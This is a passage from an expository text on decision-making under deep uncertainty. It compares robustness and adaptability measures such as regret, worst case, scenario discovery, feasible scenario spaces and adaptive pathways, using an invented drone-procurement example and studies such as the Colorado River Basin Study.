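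González and Heracleous's case study in the special issue is about NASA's Johnson Space Center, which manages much of the agency's human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of the growing abilities of private companies and other countries. At a retreat in 2006, the leaders rejected these scenarios and wrote their own, which reinforced their existing assumptions. Many of the leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic.

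The centre gradually accepted a rejected idea from one scenario, that it should connect NASA with commercial and international partners, and later formed alliances and created the post of chief technologist. González and Heracleous see these changes as a delayed effect of the scenarios. One of the two researchers had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, which gave the study unusual access but also made it partly a participant's account. The centre might have made the same changes without any scenarios once private companies were building spacecraft.

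## Testing whether an option is robust across the space

A good story may persuade managers to take a danger seriously, but it won't show them which option works best against it. To find out, they have to test every option under a range of conditions and compare the results. An option can do very well in one condition and fail in another, so the method of comparison can change which option they choose.

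### Three drones in nine conditions

Suppose experts have told the relief agency that its two critical uncertainties are weather and communications. The weather may be calm, moderate or severe, and the radio link to the drone may be full, intermittent or absent. The agency tests three drones in all nine combinations and scores each drone in each one from 0 to 100. The lowest score it will accept is 60. The numbers are invented.

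Drone P suits the forecast, which is calm weather with full communications. Drone R is slower but sturdier, and it can navigate without an operator. Drone Q is a compromise between them. The agency has to use whichever drone it buys without refitting it.

| Weather | Communications | Score P | Score Q | Score R | Regret P | Regret Q | Regret R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Full | 100 | 80 | 70 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
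| Calm | Intermittent | 60 | 70 | 68 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Calm | None | 10 | 40 | 62 | 52 | 22 | 0 |
| Moderate | Full | 70 | 75 | 68 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Moderate | Intermittent | 40 | 62 | 65 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Moderate | None | 5 | 35 | 60 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| Severe | Full | 20 | 45 | 62 | 42 | 17 | 0 |
| Severe | Intermittent | 10 | 35 | 60 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Severe | None | 0 | 15 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 0 |

A drone's regret is the gap between its score in a scenario and the best score any of the three drones achieves there. In calm weather with no communications, for example, R has the best score, 62, and P scores 10, so P's regret is 52.

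### Three criteria

Let u(i, s) be the score of option i in scenario s, N the number of scenarios and m the pass mark. The simplest criterion is the share of scenarios that an option passes:

share passed = (number of scenarios with u(i, s) ≥ m) / N

P passes three of the nine, Q passes four and R passes eight. Decision theorists call this the domain criterion.

A more cautious agency could compare the drones by their worst scores and buy the one with the highest:

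worst case = minimum over s of u(i, s)

The worst scores are 0 for P, 15 for Q and 50 for R. This criterion is usually credited to the statistician Abraham Wald.

The third criterion, from Leonard Savage, uses regret. The agency finds each drone's largest regret and buys the drone for which it is smallest:

maximum regret = maximum over s of [best score in s − u(i, s)]

The maximum regrets are 55 for P, 35 for Q and 30 for R.

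R comes first on all three criteria, but it has a cost. In the forecast conditions it scores 30 points less than P, and the agency might reasonably prefer P if it trusted the forecast enough. Let q be the probability of the forecast conditions, and suppose the other eight scenarios are equally likely. Over those eight, P averages 26.9 and R averages 61.9. P then has the higher expected score if

100q + 26.9(1 − q) > 70q + 61.9(1 − q)

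which requires q to be more than about 54%.

### When the criteria disagree

R wins on all three criteria here partly because its only failure is mild. If R scored 14 instead of 50 in severe weather with no communications, it would still pass eight scenarios, but that single change would make Q the choice under the other two criteria. Q would have the highest worst score, 15 against R's 14. It would also have the smallest maximum regret, 25 against R's 30, because it would be the best drone available in those conditions.

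The share of scenarios passed is less sensitive to one disaster but more sensitive to the pass mark. R scores exactly 60 in two of the eight scenarios it passes. If the agency raised the pass mark to 61, R would pass six scenarios, which is still more than Q's four and P's two. At 70, R would pass only one, P two and Q three, so Q would win. An agency that uses this criterion therefore needs a reason for its pass mark, such as how quickly insulin spoils.

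Regret depends on which options are being compared. Suppose one drone scores 60 in calm weather and 50 in a storm, and another scores 50 and 65. Their maximum regrets are 15 and 10, so an agency that minimizes maximum regret buys the second. Adding a third drone that scores 80 in calm weather and 0 in a storm raises the first two drones' maximum regrets to 20 and 30. The agency should now buy the first drone, even though it would not choose the third and the first two drones' scores have not changed.

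*Supporting DMDU* (Kwakkel and Haasnoot, 2019), a guide to methods for deciding under deep uncertainty, sorts such measures by whether analysts judge each option by itself or against the others, and by whether they apply a threshold or use a statistic such as the minimum. Other measures combine statistics. Hurwicz's rule, for example, gives a weight of α to an option's best score and 1 − α to its worst. P would win under this rule only if α were above 0.625, which is quite optimistic for a drone that may score 0.

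Some analysts combine an option's average score with its variance, so that erratic results lower its rating. Kwakkel and Haasnoot point out that this penalizes unusually good results as well as bad ones. If an engineer raised R's score in calm weather with full communications from 70 to 100, the variance of R's scores would rise, even though R would do at least as well as before in every scenario.

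*An uncertain future, deep uncertainty, scenarios, robustness and adaptation* (Maier, Guillaume and colleagues, 2016) favours measures based on a minimum acceptable performance when planners cannot rank futures by likelihood. This makes sense where there is a real threshold, such as a legal standard for drinking water. If a single failure would end the programme, an option's worst-case performance is a better guide than the number of futures in which it meets the threshold.

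### Robust decision making

The scores for three drones in nine scenarios fit into one table, but a plan for a river or an energy system may depend on dozens of uncertain quantities. Analysts then need a computer model to produce the scores, and the model may be unreliable.

This problem caused an argument at the RAND Corporation in 1982. As a British task force sailed to the Falkland Islands, researchers who distrusted RAND's combat simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the war. Both sides' forces were known and there was time to run the models. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful insight could be from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

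A model can help show which assumptions would make a plan fail, even if nobody knows which are true. RAND researchers developed this idea into a method called robust decision making. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still presents the method as a way to improve decisions without improving predictions.

*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* sets out four steps:

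1. The people involved agree on the options, the uncertainties, the measures of success and a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each option through the model under a very large number of combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions in which each option does badly.
4. They compare the options' strengths and weaknesses, redesign them if necessary and repeat the process.

As in the Boston reservoir study, the analysis starts with the options instead of a forecast, so people who disagree about the future can still work together.

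### Scenario discovery

Step three is scenario discovery, the method behind the computer-derived scenarios that Parker and colleagues studied. Drone P, for example, fails in six of the nine conditions. A short description of these failures would be more useful to the agency than a list, especially if there were thousands of them. One candidate is "the weather is moderate or worse". P fails in five of the six conditions it covers. Adding "and communications are less than full" narrows the description to four conditions, and P fails in all of them.

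Analysts compare such descriptions by density and coverage. Density is the share of cases inside the description that are failures, and coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it. The first description has 83% density and 83% coverage. The second has 100% density but 67% coverage, because it leaves out P's failures in calm weather with no communications and in severe weather with full communications. Q's failures are easier to describe, because Q fails exactly when the weather is severe or communications are absent.

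With many variables, analysts usually leave the search to an algorithm. A common one is the Patient Rule Induction Method. It starts with a box containing every model run and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest density of failures in the box. Density tends to rise as the box shrinks, but coverage falls, so the analyst has to decide when to stop. An analyst who wants a memorable warning may accept a lower density to get a description with only two variables.

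### The Colorado River

One of the most extensive applications is the US Bureau of Reclamation's Colorado River Basin Study, published in 2012. The river supplies water or power to nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres. Seven states share it under a 1922 agreement, and a later treaty gives part of the water to Mexico.

The Bureau, the states and RAND tested the existing system of dams and rules in 23,508 futures. They combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how operators would run the reservoirs. Some flow sequences came from measurements or evidence of the ancient climate, and others from climate models. For each future, the Bureau's planning model simulated the system month by month from 2012 to 2060.

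Two of the main tests concerned water supply. The flow from the upper to the lower basin had to average at least 7.5 million acre-feet (about 9 cubic kilometres) a year over any ten years, and Lake Mead's surface had to stay above 1,000 feet. The system failed one or both tests in many of the futures.

Scenario discovery showed that the lower basin was vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. The Bureau named this scenario "Low Historical Supply" because such conditions had occurred in the historical record, so even a repeat of part of that record could cause a shortage.

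The analysts also described these flows in terms of temperature and precipitation. The climate-model projections were all at least 2 °F warmer than the past, and the vulnerable cases were those with less than 105% of historical precipitation. The basin could therefore get slightly more rain and snow than before and still run short of water, a risk that a planner looking only at a precipitation forecast would miss.

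Neither of the two simplest fixed plans was robust. Keeping the current system led to the most regret in dry futures, while carrying out every proposed measure led to the most regret in wet ones, where much of the spending was unnecessary. The study therefore also tested plans that added measures as conditions changed.

The results depend on the planning model, which the parties had to accept before the analysis began. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* warns that changing a study's boundaries or aims later can be difficult and expensive. This matters when people disagree about the problem itself, and one remedy is to use rival models. For example, Pruyt and Kwakkel looked for effective policies on homegrown terrorism using three models, each based on a different explanation of why people become terrorists.

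Computing time is another limit. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) found 16 tools that together support all the main parts of such an analysis, but reported persistent difficulties with large problems. If analysts try 1,000 designs in 1,000 scenarios and each run takes a minute, one computer needs almost two years.

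### Measuring the feasible scenario space

An option's feasible scenario space is the part of the scenario space in which it succeeds at acceptable risk. Bowden and colleagues proposed this concept partly to reduce the work of testing. They look for the edges of the feasible space instead of testing points throughout the scenario space.

The search begins at "seed" scenarios, which for Australia's defence department would be the planning scenarios it has already approved. From each seed, analysts vary each dimension separately until the option fails, then use the breaking points to estimate the volume of the space in which the option works. With five dimensions of ten levels each, a full grid needs 100,000 tests, but a search along the five axes from one seed needs fewer than 50.

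Knowing why an option fails can be more useful than knowing the conditions in which it fails. If a drone fails at a certain wind speed because its battery runs out, a larger battery may let it fly in stronger wind, but it won't help if the frame breaks. Bowden and colleagues note that a simulation can locate the point of failure precisely, but the analyst must still work out the cause. Officers in a wargame can discuss the cause, though they can locate the point of failure only roughly.

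They also want analysts to measure how much an option, such as better surveillance, reduces the space in which the enemy can operate.

In Bowden and colleagues' invented fire-support example, the best option for a single scenario differs from the best option across the whole space. For small raids on Australia's northern coast, the package that relies on the joint force ranked first and the land-based package last. They then charted each package on five axes, one for each quality they had scored. The land-based package covered the largest area, so they call it the logical choice for an unknowable future.

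The chart also showed where the packages could be improved. The land-based package met every requirement for a war far inland except distance from the coast. But the joint package, whose weakness was safety near civilians, might be easier to improve.

The example illustrates the idea well, but the charts can make a package look more capable than it is, because a package gets the score of its best weapon on each axis. In the invented scores, attack helicopters get 0.94 for safety near civilians and 0.4 for endurance, while towed artillery gets 0.5 for safety and 1 for endurance. A package with both would get 0.94 and 1, although neither weapon can keep firing safely near civilians for long.

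The area on such a chart also depends on the order of the axes. An option with scores of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 covers twice the area it would if the same scores were ordered 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The analyst could therefore enlarge an option's apparent coverage by reordering the axes.

The option with the largest feasible space isn't always the one planners want. Bowden and colleagues draw a hypothetical map on which two options cover large areas but miss parts of the approved scenarios, while a third covers all the approved scenarios and little else. They suggest that analysts or their clients could give more weight to the regions that matter most. The choice is easy if one option works everywhere another does and in more places. Otherwise, they admit, it quickly becomes complicated.

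### Why searching one axis at a time can mislead

The three drones show the main weakness of the search, which is that it finds the same limits for P and Q even though only Q passes in all four conditions within them. Starting from calm weather with full communications, both drones still pass in moderate weather but fail in severe weather. With the weather calm, both still pass with intermittent communications but fail with none. But P scores only 40, a fail, in moderate weather with intermittent communications.

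The error grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose a drone faces five stresses, such as cold, headwind, load, rain and radio interference. Each starts at 0, and the drone succeeds only if the five add up to no more than 1:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≤ 1, with every x ≥ 0

An analyst who raises each stress alone from zero will find that the drone tolerates it up to 1. These limits suggest a five-dimensional box with sides of length 1 and a volume of 1, but the combinations of stresses the drone tolerates fill a volume of only 1/120.

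With two stresses, the true region is a triangle that fills half of a square. To add another stress, fix it at some value t. The remaining stresses must then add up to no more than 1 − t, so their region is a smaller copy of the previous one. If Vₙ is the volume with n stresses, adding up these copies gives

Vₙ = Vₙ₋₁ × ∫₀¹ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹ dt = Vₙ₋₁ / n

The option therefore succeeds in 1/2 of the box for two stresses, 1/6 for three, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five. With five stresses, it fails in more than 99% of the box the analyst drew.

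This can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second drone tolerates each stress only up to 0.8, but the stresses don't add up, so it succeeds whenever all five are below that limit. It works in a region about 39 times as large as the first drone's. Yet comparing their boxes makes the first drone seem three times as good, because the second drone's box has a volume of only 0.8⁵, or 0.33.

A search can also underestimate the range of conditions in which an option works. A tailwind may let a drone carry a load that would ground it in still air, and a search that tests load only in still air will miss this. A search that stops at the first failure will also miss any region beyond it where the drone works again.

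Bowden and colleagues recognise that dimensions interact, and say that a simulation can examine every combination if the problem is small enough. For larger problems, a few extra tests would expose the worst mistakes. If the analyst raised all five stresses together, the first drone would fail as soon as each passed 0.2. Random tests inside the box would also help. There is only about a 15% chance that any of twenty such tests would succeed, so an analyst who expected them all to succeed would soon notice the problem.

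Kwakkel and Haasnoot describe a useful two-step approach in which analysts first sample the whole space to find roughly where an option fails, then search near the edge of that region to locate the edge more exactly. This takes more tests than moving along the axes, but far fewer than a fine grid.

The result of an outward search also depends on where it starts and how the analyst measures distance. In Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory, for example, the analyst starts from one reference scenario and calculates how far conditions can move from it, in any direction, before an option might fail.

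If each one-level change in weather or communications from the forecast conditions counts as one step, R passes everywhere within three steps, while P and Q pass everywhere only within one. If a simultaneous one-level change in both also counts as a single step, the drones perform the same in each condition, but their ranking changes. R and Q now tie, because both pass everywhere within one step and fail somewhere within two, while P fails somewhere within one step.

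Maier and colleagues think that measures of this kind are less suitable for highly uncertain futures, because planners may have no credible best guess to start from. Searching from several seeds reduces this problem, as long as the seeds aren't all versions of the same forecast.

### Whether counting scenarios hides probabilities

Robust methods are meant to help people who can't agree on probabilities, but a critic could say that the methods use probabilities anyway. The share of scenarios that an option passes equals its probability of passing if every scenario is equally likely, and the volume of a feasible scenario space equals the probability of success if every point in the space is equally likely. Not knowing which of two futures is more likely is different from knowing that they are equally likely, so these measures seem to add information that nobody has.

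The number of scenarios an option passes depends on how the analyst divides the categories. Suppose another drone, T, can fly in any weather but needs full communications. It passes three of the nine scenarios, while Q passes four. The analyst then divides severe weather into gales, thunderstorms and blizzards, which makes 15 scenarios, and the drones do as well in each as they did in severe weather. T now passes five and Q still passes four, so T is ahead, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the weather or the drones.

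Volumes also depend on how each axis is measured. Suppose one drone works at any temperature but only in winds up to half the maximum speed, and another works in any wind but across only 40% of the temperature range. If the wind axis measures speed, the first covers 50% of the space and the second 40%. The force of wind on a drone grows with the square of the wind speed, so if the axis measures force instead, the first covers only 25% and the second still covers 40%.

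A sentence such as "R passed eight tests out of nine" only describes the tests, and nobody has to read the share as a probability. But an agency that buys T because it passed more tests than Q is giving each test the same weight. Even if the agency defended those weights as a judgement about importance instead of likelihood, it would still have to explain why three kinds of severe weather should get three times the weight of one.

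A better reply is that some options can be compared without weighting the scenarios. At a pass mark of 60, R passes everywhere that Q passes, and Q passes everywhere that P passes. R is therefore at least as likely to pass as P or Q, whatever the probabilities are and however analysts divide the scenarios. Analysts should check for this pattern before counting the scenarios each option passes. The check doesn't settle the choice between Q and T, since each passes in conditions where the other fails.

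Using the worst case or the maximum regret also avoids the objection, because dividing a scenario into several identical ones changes neither. But both criteria depend heavily on which extreme scenarios the analyst includes. If the agency adds a hurricane in which every drone scores 0, all three drones have the same worst score, and the agency can no longer use the worst case to choose between them.

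The remaining possibility is to discuss probabilities openly after the tests. The earlier figure of 54% partly did this, but it was calculated on the assumption that the other eight scenarios were equally likely. Without that assumption, the break-even point can be anywhere from 0% to about 65%. It is highest if the only alternative to the forecast is moderate weather with no communications, where P is 55 points worse than R. If the only alternative is moderate weather with full communications, P is better than R in both scenarios, whatever their probabilities.

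An agency that cares about average scores should therefore buy P if it thinks the forecast is more than 65% likely, whatever it believes about the other conditions. If it buys R, it is acting as if the forecast is no more than 65% likely. The critic is right that the choice commits the agency to a view about probability, but only to a range, and people who could never agree on nine separate probabilities may be able to agree on a range.

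Robalino and Lempert used a similar approach in *Carrots and Sticks for New Technology* (2000), which compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology. They generated 1,611 futures from a model with 30 uncertain inputs. Because they chose the futures to be as different as possible, the share in which a policy did well does not estimate its chance of success.

The analysis mapped which policy was better under different beliefs about the probability that market problems would slow the spread of new technology and the probability that climate change would do serious damage. The tax alone was better when both problems were unlikely, and the combination was better over most of the map.

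The same objection applies to "most of the map", which counts beliefs just as the earlier methods counted scenarios. But readers don't have to measure areas. They can find the point that matches their own beliefs and see which policy does better there, and how much they would lose if they were wrong. The combination lost relatively little where the tax alone was better, much less than the tax alone lost where the combination was better.

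RAND's *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* also considers beliefs about the future only at the end. It examined the plan of the El Dorado Irrigation District in California. If the climate stayed as it had been and new supplies arrived as expected, the plan was 100% reliable in the west of the district and 94% reliable in the east. The analysts found the conditions in which the plan would do worse, then showed how the agency's expectations about those conditions could guide its choice of additional measures.

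Bloom's *Changing Midstream* (2015) concludes that if the chance of a severe decline in the Colorado River's flow reaches about 30%, the measures in the Basin Study will probably not be enough, and the states will need to consider larger changes such as water markets and new pricing.

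## Testing whether an option can adapt

In the comparison of the three drones, the agency couldn't refit the one it bought, and R was the most robust under that restriction. But Bowden and colleagues advise planners who face an unknowable future to choose the most plastic options. To follow that advice, the agency has to measure how far it can change each drone, how quickly and at what cost.

### Refitting the drones

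One measure of an option's adaptability is the share of scenarios that its owners can make it pass within a given cost and time:

adaptability of i at budget b = (number of scenarios s that i passes after some change costing at most b and taking at most T(s)) / N

Here N is the number of scenarios, and T(s) is the time available in scenario s before a failure the owners can't recover from. Leaving the option alone counts as a change that costs nothing and takes no time. With a budget of zero, the measure is therefore the share of scenarios the option passes unchanged, unless some useful change is free.

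Q fails whenever the weather is severe or communications are absent. Suppose its manufacturer sells a kit for each problem at 10 units. The communications kit lets Q navigate without an operator, and the weather kit strengthens its frame and seals its motors. P's kits cost 30 units each because its frame leaves no room for them, and nobody sells a kit that would fix R's one failure. The table shows how many of the nine conditions each drone can pass.

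| Refitting budget | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

The first 10 units help Q so much because either kit lets it fly in two more conditions. With the communications kit, Q can fly without communications in calm or moderate weather. With the weather kit, it can fly in severe weather with at least intermittent communications. Only severe weather with no communications requires both kits.

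Q passes eight conditions on a budget of 10 only if the agency can wait to see which kit it needs. If it has to choose a kit before the season starts, Q passes six conditions and R is still ahead. Adaptability therefore depends on both what the owners can afford and what they know when they choose.

The agency also has to fit the kit in time. If a refit takes six weeks and the clinics run out of insulin in ten days, Q passes only the four conditions it could handle as built, whatever the budget.

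The time available to adapt can differ between scenarios. The agency might hear months ahead that a radio network was closing, but get only a few days' notice of a storm. Even with 20 units to spend, it could then refit Q for lost communications but not for severe weather, and Q would pass only six of the nine conditions. Q could pass all nine if the agency fitted the weather kit when it bought the drone and kept the other 10 units for the communications kit.

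A scenario that describes only a final state, such as severe weather with no communications, doesn't show whether there was time for a refit. Maier and colleagues point out that plans meant to change need scenarios that describe how conditions develop, whereas planners often test fixed plans against one or two end states.

Another way to measure adaptability is by its average cost. Q needs no kit in four conditions, one kit in another four and both kits in the last, so its average cost is 60/9, or about 6.7 units. R has no average cost because it fails in its ninth condition however much is spent.

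*Strategic Positioning in Tactical Scenario Planning* (Whitacre, Abbass and colleagues, 2009) uses a version of this average that weights each scenario by its probability. It measures the cost of turning a plan into the best one for each scenario, so a plan that is already good enough can look expensive to adapt. In its small example, with five types of equipment and four scenarios, planners had to trade off robustness, the risk of failure and the cost of adapting.

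### A study of 45,495 air fleets

Wesolkowski, Mazurek and colleagues (2009), in *Robustness and Adaptability Analysis of Future Military Air Transportation Fleets*, calculated the share of scenarios that fleets could handle at different levels of extra spending. They invented ten types of aircraft and 100 missions. Each of their 100 scenarios was one simulated year of flying, with a random frequency and length for every mission.

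For each scenario, an evolutionary algorithm searched for fleets that could fly all the missions cheaply and quickly. Such an algorithm starts with random candidates, then repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. After the team removed duplicates within each scenario, 45,495 fleets remained.

The team then checked every fleet against every scenario. A fleet passed if it included all the aircraft in at least one of the fleets that the algorithm had found for that scenario. For example, if two large transports and three small ones are enough for a certain year, a fleet of two large and five small transports can handle that year as well. If a fleet failed, the team calculated the cheapest set of extra aircraft that would make it pass.

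With no extra spending, about 5,000 fleets, or 11%, could handle more than 90% of the scenarios. If spending on each fleet could rise by 1%, more than 10,000 could do so. With a 5% rise, virtually all of them could.

Adaptability appears to cost almost nothing in these figures because the scenarios were very similar. The missions in every simulated year came from the same distributions, and with 100 missions in a year, the busy and quiet ones largely cancelled out. A fleet built for one year was therefore nearly right for the others.

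In a second experiment, the team multiplied the mission frequencies in each scenario by a random number between 1 and 2, so that some years were up to twice as busy as others. The fleets became much less adaptable, and an extra 5% had a much smaller effect than before.

A rough calculation explains the fall. Suppose the cost of a fleet rises in proportion to demand. A fleet built for the quietest year, with a multiplier of 1, can handle multipliers up to 1.05 if it grows by 5%. Since the multipliers are spread evenly between 1 and 2, this covers 5% of the scenarios. Even if the fleet grows by 50%, it can handle only half of them.

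An adaptability score therefore depends on both the fleet and the set of scenarios used to test it. A defence ministry could make its fleet look adaptable by testing it against many scenarios that all resemble last year. Wesolkowski and colleagues sensibly recommend a realistic representation of all possible future scenarios, but planners under deep uncertainty may not know what would be realistic. They can at least report the score for several ranges of demand.

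A different weakness of the subset test is that it can reject a capable fleet. Two of the invented aircraft can carry 200 and 58 units of one kind of cargo. Suppose these units are passengers and a scenario requires airlifting 200 people. The larger aircraft can carry them all and costs much less than four of the smaller ones, so the algorithm will probably propose only fleets that include it. A fleet of four smaller aircraft could carry 232 people, but it would fail the test because it doesn't contain any of the proposed fleets.

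The algorithm can't list every fleet that would work, because there are about 10¹⁰¹ ways of assigning aircraft to the missions. A more accurate test would try to schedule each scenario's missions with the aircraft the fleet has, though this would take far more computing.

The subset test makes fleets look less adaptable than they are, but the study also makes them look more adaptable by limiting only the money available for extra aircraft and not the time. An air force that needs two more transports next month can't have them if the manufacturer takes four years to deliver, even if they would add only 1% to the cost of the fleet.

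### Paths from the present fleet

The choice of which aircraft to add also affects how a fleet can be improved later. Wesolkowski and colleagues followed one fleet from the first experiment through several rounds of spending. They found three ways to improve it for an extra 1%. The three resulting fleets had four, six and thirteen useful improvements available at the 2% level, making 23 larger fleets. Only four of the 23 could improve further at the 3% level. An air force that bought one of the other 19 would have a more capable fleet but would need a larger budget increase to improve it again.

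*Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (Abbass, Bender and colleagues, 2009) proposes a three-stage method for mapping such paths over decades. In its example, a hypothetical army must decide on 1 January 2000 which vehicles to order, given the fleet it may need in 2025. It can choose among six types of vehicle and has $0.5 billion to spend over the next five years.

The first stage is to write a few very different scenarios. A committee of experts chose three factors: superiority in firepower, the ability to negotiate, and logistics. It gave each factor three levels and kept three of the 27 combinations. Offensive operations dominate in one scenario, while in another, conflicts end in negotiation or the army mostly does humanitarian work.

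In the second stage, the team used a computer to generate 1,000 specific problems for each scenario. Each problem is a list of transport tasks with a start time, duration, maximum delay and quantity to move for each task. For each problem, an evolutionary algorithm searched for fleets that could complete every task at low cost and had similar numbers of each vehicle type. The balance between types was a rough substitute for robustness, because a balanced fleet is less likely to run out of one type if the tasks change. The computer then tested the fleets on the problems from all three scenarios and scored them by the cost of the tasks they left undone.

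The third stage reduces the results to something planners can use. The computer groups fleets that differ by no more than $0.5 billion. For each group, it makes a combined fleet with enough of every type to match any fleet in the group. If one fleet has ten trucks and four armoured vehicles and another has eight trucks and six armoured vehicles, the combined fleet has ten trucks and six armoured vehicles. The computer then groups the combined fleets the same way and repeats this until the groups stop changing.

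Abbass and colleagues call the result a capability evolution network. It starts at the present fleet, and each link leads to a larger fleet that leaves fewer tasks undone. No link costs more than $0.5 billion, so if its budget stays the same, the army can afford one link every five years, or five links by 2025. Planners can look for a purchase that leads towards good fleets for all three scenarios and delay any purchase that is useful in only one.

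The network of all 139,769 different fleets was too large to print, so the team kept only the cheapest fleet for each of the 3,000 problems, which gave 18 groups. This made the network readable, but it removed expensive fleets that might have been better starting points for later purchases.

The links also lead only to larger fleets, but a real army might sell vehicles, convert them or let them wear out. The vehicles on a path have to stay useful until the army reaches the end of it, which is far from certain over 25 years.

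### Counting the good outcomes kept open

Jonathan Rosenhead, an operational researcher, had worked since the 1960s on a simpler way to judge a first step. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, scores an initial decision by the share of acceptable final options that it leaves open:

score of decision d = n(S_d) / n(S)

S is the set of all options that would perform acceptably at the end of the planning period, S_d is the part of that set still reachable after decision d, and n is the number of members in a set. He calls this score "robustness", but it measures something closer to plasticity. A decision scores well if it keeps many acceptable options reachable, even if it doesn't perform well in every scenario.

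Dyson and Oliveira (2007), in *Flexibility, Robustness and Real Options*, apply the count to a firm that wants to generate electricity in Britain. The firm can buy a gas plant, buy a coal plant or wait, and it can invest again two years later. They judge each final portfolio under four scenarios that combine high or low gas prices with high or low electricity prices.

If both prices are high, five of the possible portfolios are good. The firm can still reach three of them if it starts with gas, three if it starts with coal and two if it waits, so the scores are 3/5, 3/5 and 2/5. Waiting therefore doesn't always keep the most options open, because some opportunities disappear while the firm waits.

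Dyson and Oliveira also count the bad portfolios that can still be reached after each decision, and call this number the decision's "debility". If gas prices are high and electricity prices low, owning two gas plants is catastrophic, and starting with gas leaves more bad portfolios reachable than any other choice. Over all four scenarios, coal did at least as well as the other choices on both measures.

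The count is easy to make and needs no probabilities, but it gives every good outcome the same value. In another of their examples, one decision keeps open five of the six desirable outcomes in a scenario, but the one the firm gives up may be the best.

Like the share of scenarios passed, the count depends on how finely planners divide the categories. Rosenhead didn't want planners to follow the scores mechanically. According to Dyson and Oliveira, he meant the analysis to start people thinking about their situation, and it is probably most useful for spotting a first step that rules out nearly everything else.

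### Pathways, signposts and triggers

A network or a tree shows which options planners could take next, but not when to switch. An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of options with rules for when to switch from one to the next. A signpost is something planners measure regularly to see whether the current option will keep working. A trigger is the signpost value at which they start the next step.

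Walker calls this approach dynamic robustness, or flexibility, and contrasts it with the static robustness of a plan that works without being changed. Maier and colleagues explain that the individual options on a pathway need not be robust, because each suits particular conditions. Planners get acceptable results across the scenarios by switching between options.

The trigger has to come before the current option fails. Suppose the relief agency's depot can send out 100 packages a day, and opening a second depot takes two years. The agency should start work on the second depot when daily demand reaches

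trigger = capacity − (fastest plausible growth × time needed)

If demand can grow by at most 10 packages a day each year, the trigger is 100 − 10 × 2 = 80. If it can grow by 20, the trigger is 60. An agency that already sends out 60 packages a day would then have to start building immediately, so it would gain nothing from a pathway.

This is why Maier and colleagues favour a fixed plan when changes take a long time to implement compared with how fast conditions are changing. They favour adaptation when the future is very uncertain and the parts of the plan are easy to alter. These considerations can conflict. A city planning its water supply for the next 50 years can't predict its population or rainfall, which favours adaptation, but reservoirs take years to build and are hard to alter afterwards, which favours a fixed plan.

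They describe a compromise for such cases. The city reviews its plan at fixed intervals, each long enough to build whatever it decides on next. At each review, it chooses works that should perform well until the next review and that limit later choices as little as possible.

An early trigger gives the agency time to build but increases the risk of building a depot it doesn't need. Demand might reach 80 packages a day and stay there for a decade, leaving the second depot empty. The agency can reduce this risk by splitting the step in two. When demand reaches 70, it could get planning permission and find a contractor. This is cheap and might cut the remaining work to one year. The agency could then wait until demand reached 90 before starting to build.

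Derbyshire and Wright's objection to early warnings is weaker if the agency counts the packages it has to deliver, because the count rises whatever the cause. A good signpost therefore measures the condition that would make the option fail, or something very close to it.

Some conditions give no usable signal in advance. Demand for medicine may grow over several years, but an enemy who plans to jam the agency's radio links has good reason to keep the jammer off until it is needed. For dangers like this, the agency needs a drone that can already fly without communications, or one it can refit before the delay does serious harm.

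### Overlapping parts as a source of plasticity

Buying kits and depots takes time, but a fleet can also adapt by using its existing vehicles differently, though only if they can do more than one job. Biologists use the word "degeneracy" for different parts that can do some of the same jobs, as distinct from redundancy, in which the parts are identical.

A small example shows why partial overlap can help. Suppose a fleet of four vehicles handles four kinds of job, A, B, C and D. Each vehicle can do two kinds, but only one job a day. In the redundant fleet, two vehicles do A or B and two do C or D. In the degenerate fleet, one vehicle does A or B, one does B or C, one does C or D, and one does D or A. Both fleets can handle a day with one job of each kind.

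Suppose that one day there are two C jobs, one B job, one D job and no A jobs. The redundant fleet has only two vehicles that can do the three C and D jobs, so one job goes undone while a vehicle sits idle. No vehicle in the degenerate fleet can switch directly from A to C, but the A-or-B vehicle can take over the B job, which frees the B-or-C vehicle to do the second C job.

Four jobs can be divided among the four kinds in 35 ways. The degenerate fleet can handle 15 of these combinations and the redundant fleet only nine. But if demand moves only between A and B, or between C and D, only nine combinations are possible. The redundant fleet can handle all nine, while the degenerate fleet fails on two, such as a day with two B jobs and two C jobs.

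Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Mechanics*, found a similar pattern in larger simulations. Each vehicle could do two kinds of task and split its time between them. A genetic algorithm designed fleets to minimize unfinished work across ten scenarios. The study compared fleets in which any two vehicles had to have either both tasks or neither in common with fleets in which they could also share just one.

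When demand moved only between fixed pairs of tasks that matched the redundant vehicles, the redundant fleets reached the best possible result. The degenerate fleets improved quickly but didn't always reach it. The team then tested both on new scenarios in which demand could move between any two tasks. Both did worse than before, but the degenerate fleets substantially outperformed the redundant ones.

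In some runs, the team also changed the scenarios completely halfway through and let the algorithm redesign the fleets. The degenerate fleets improved faster after the change. This is evidence of plasticity as used here, because it concerns how quickly planners can alter a fleet as well as how well it works unaltered.

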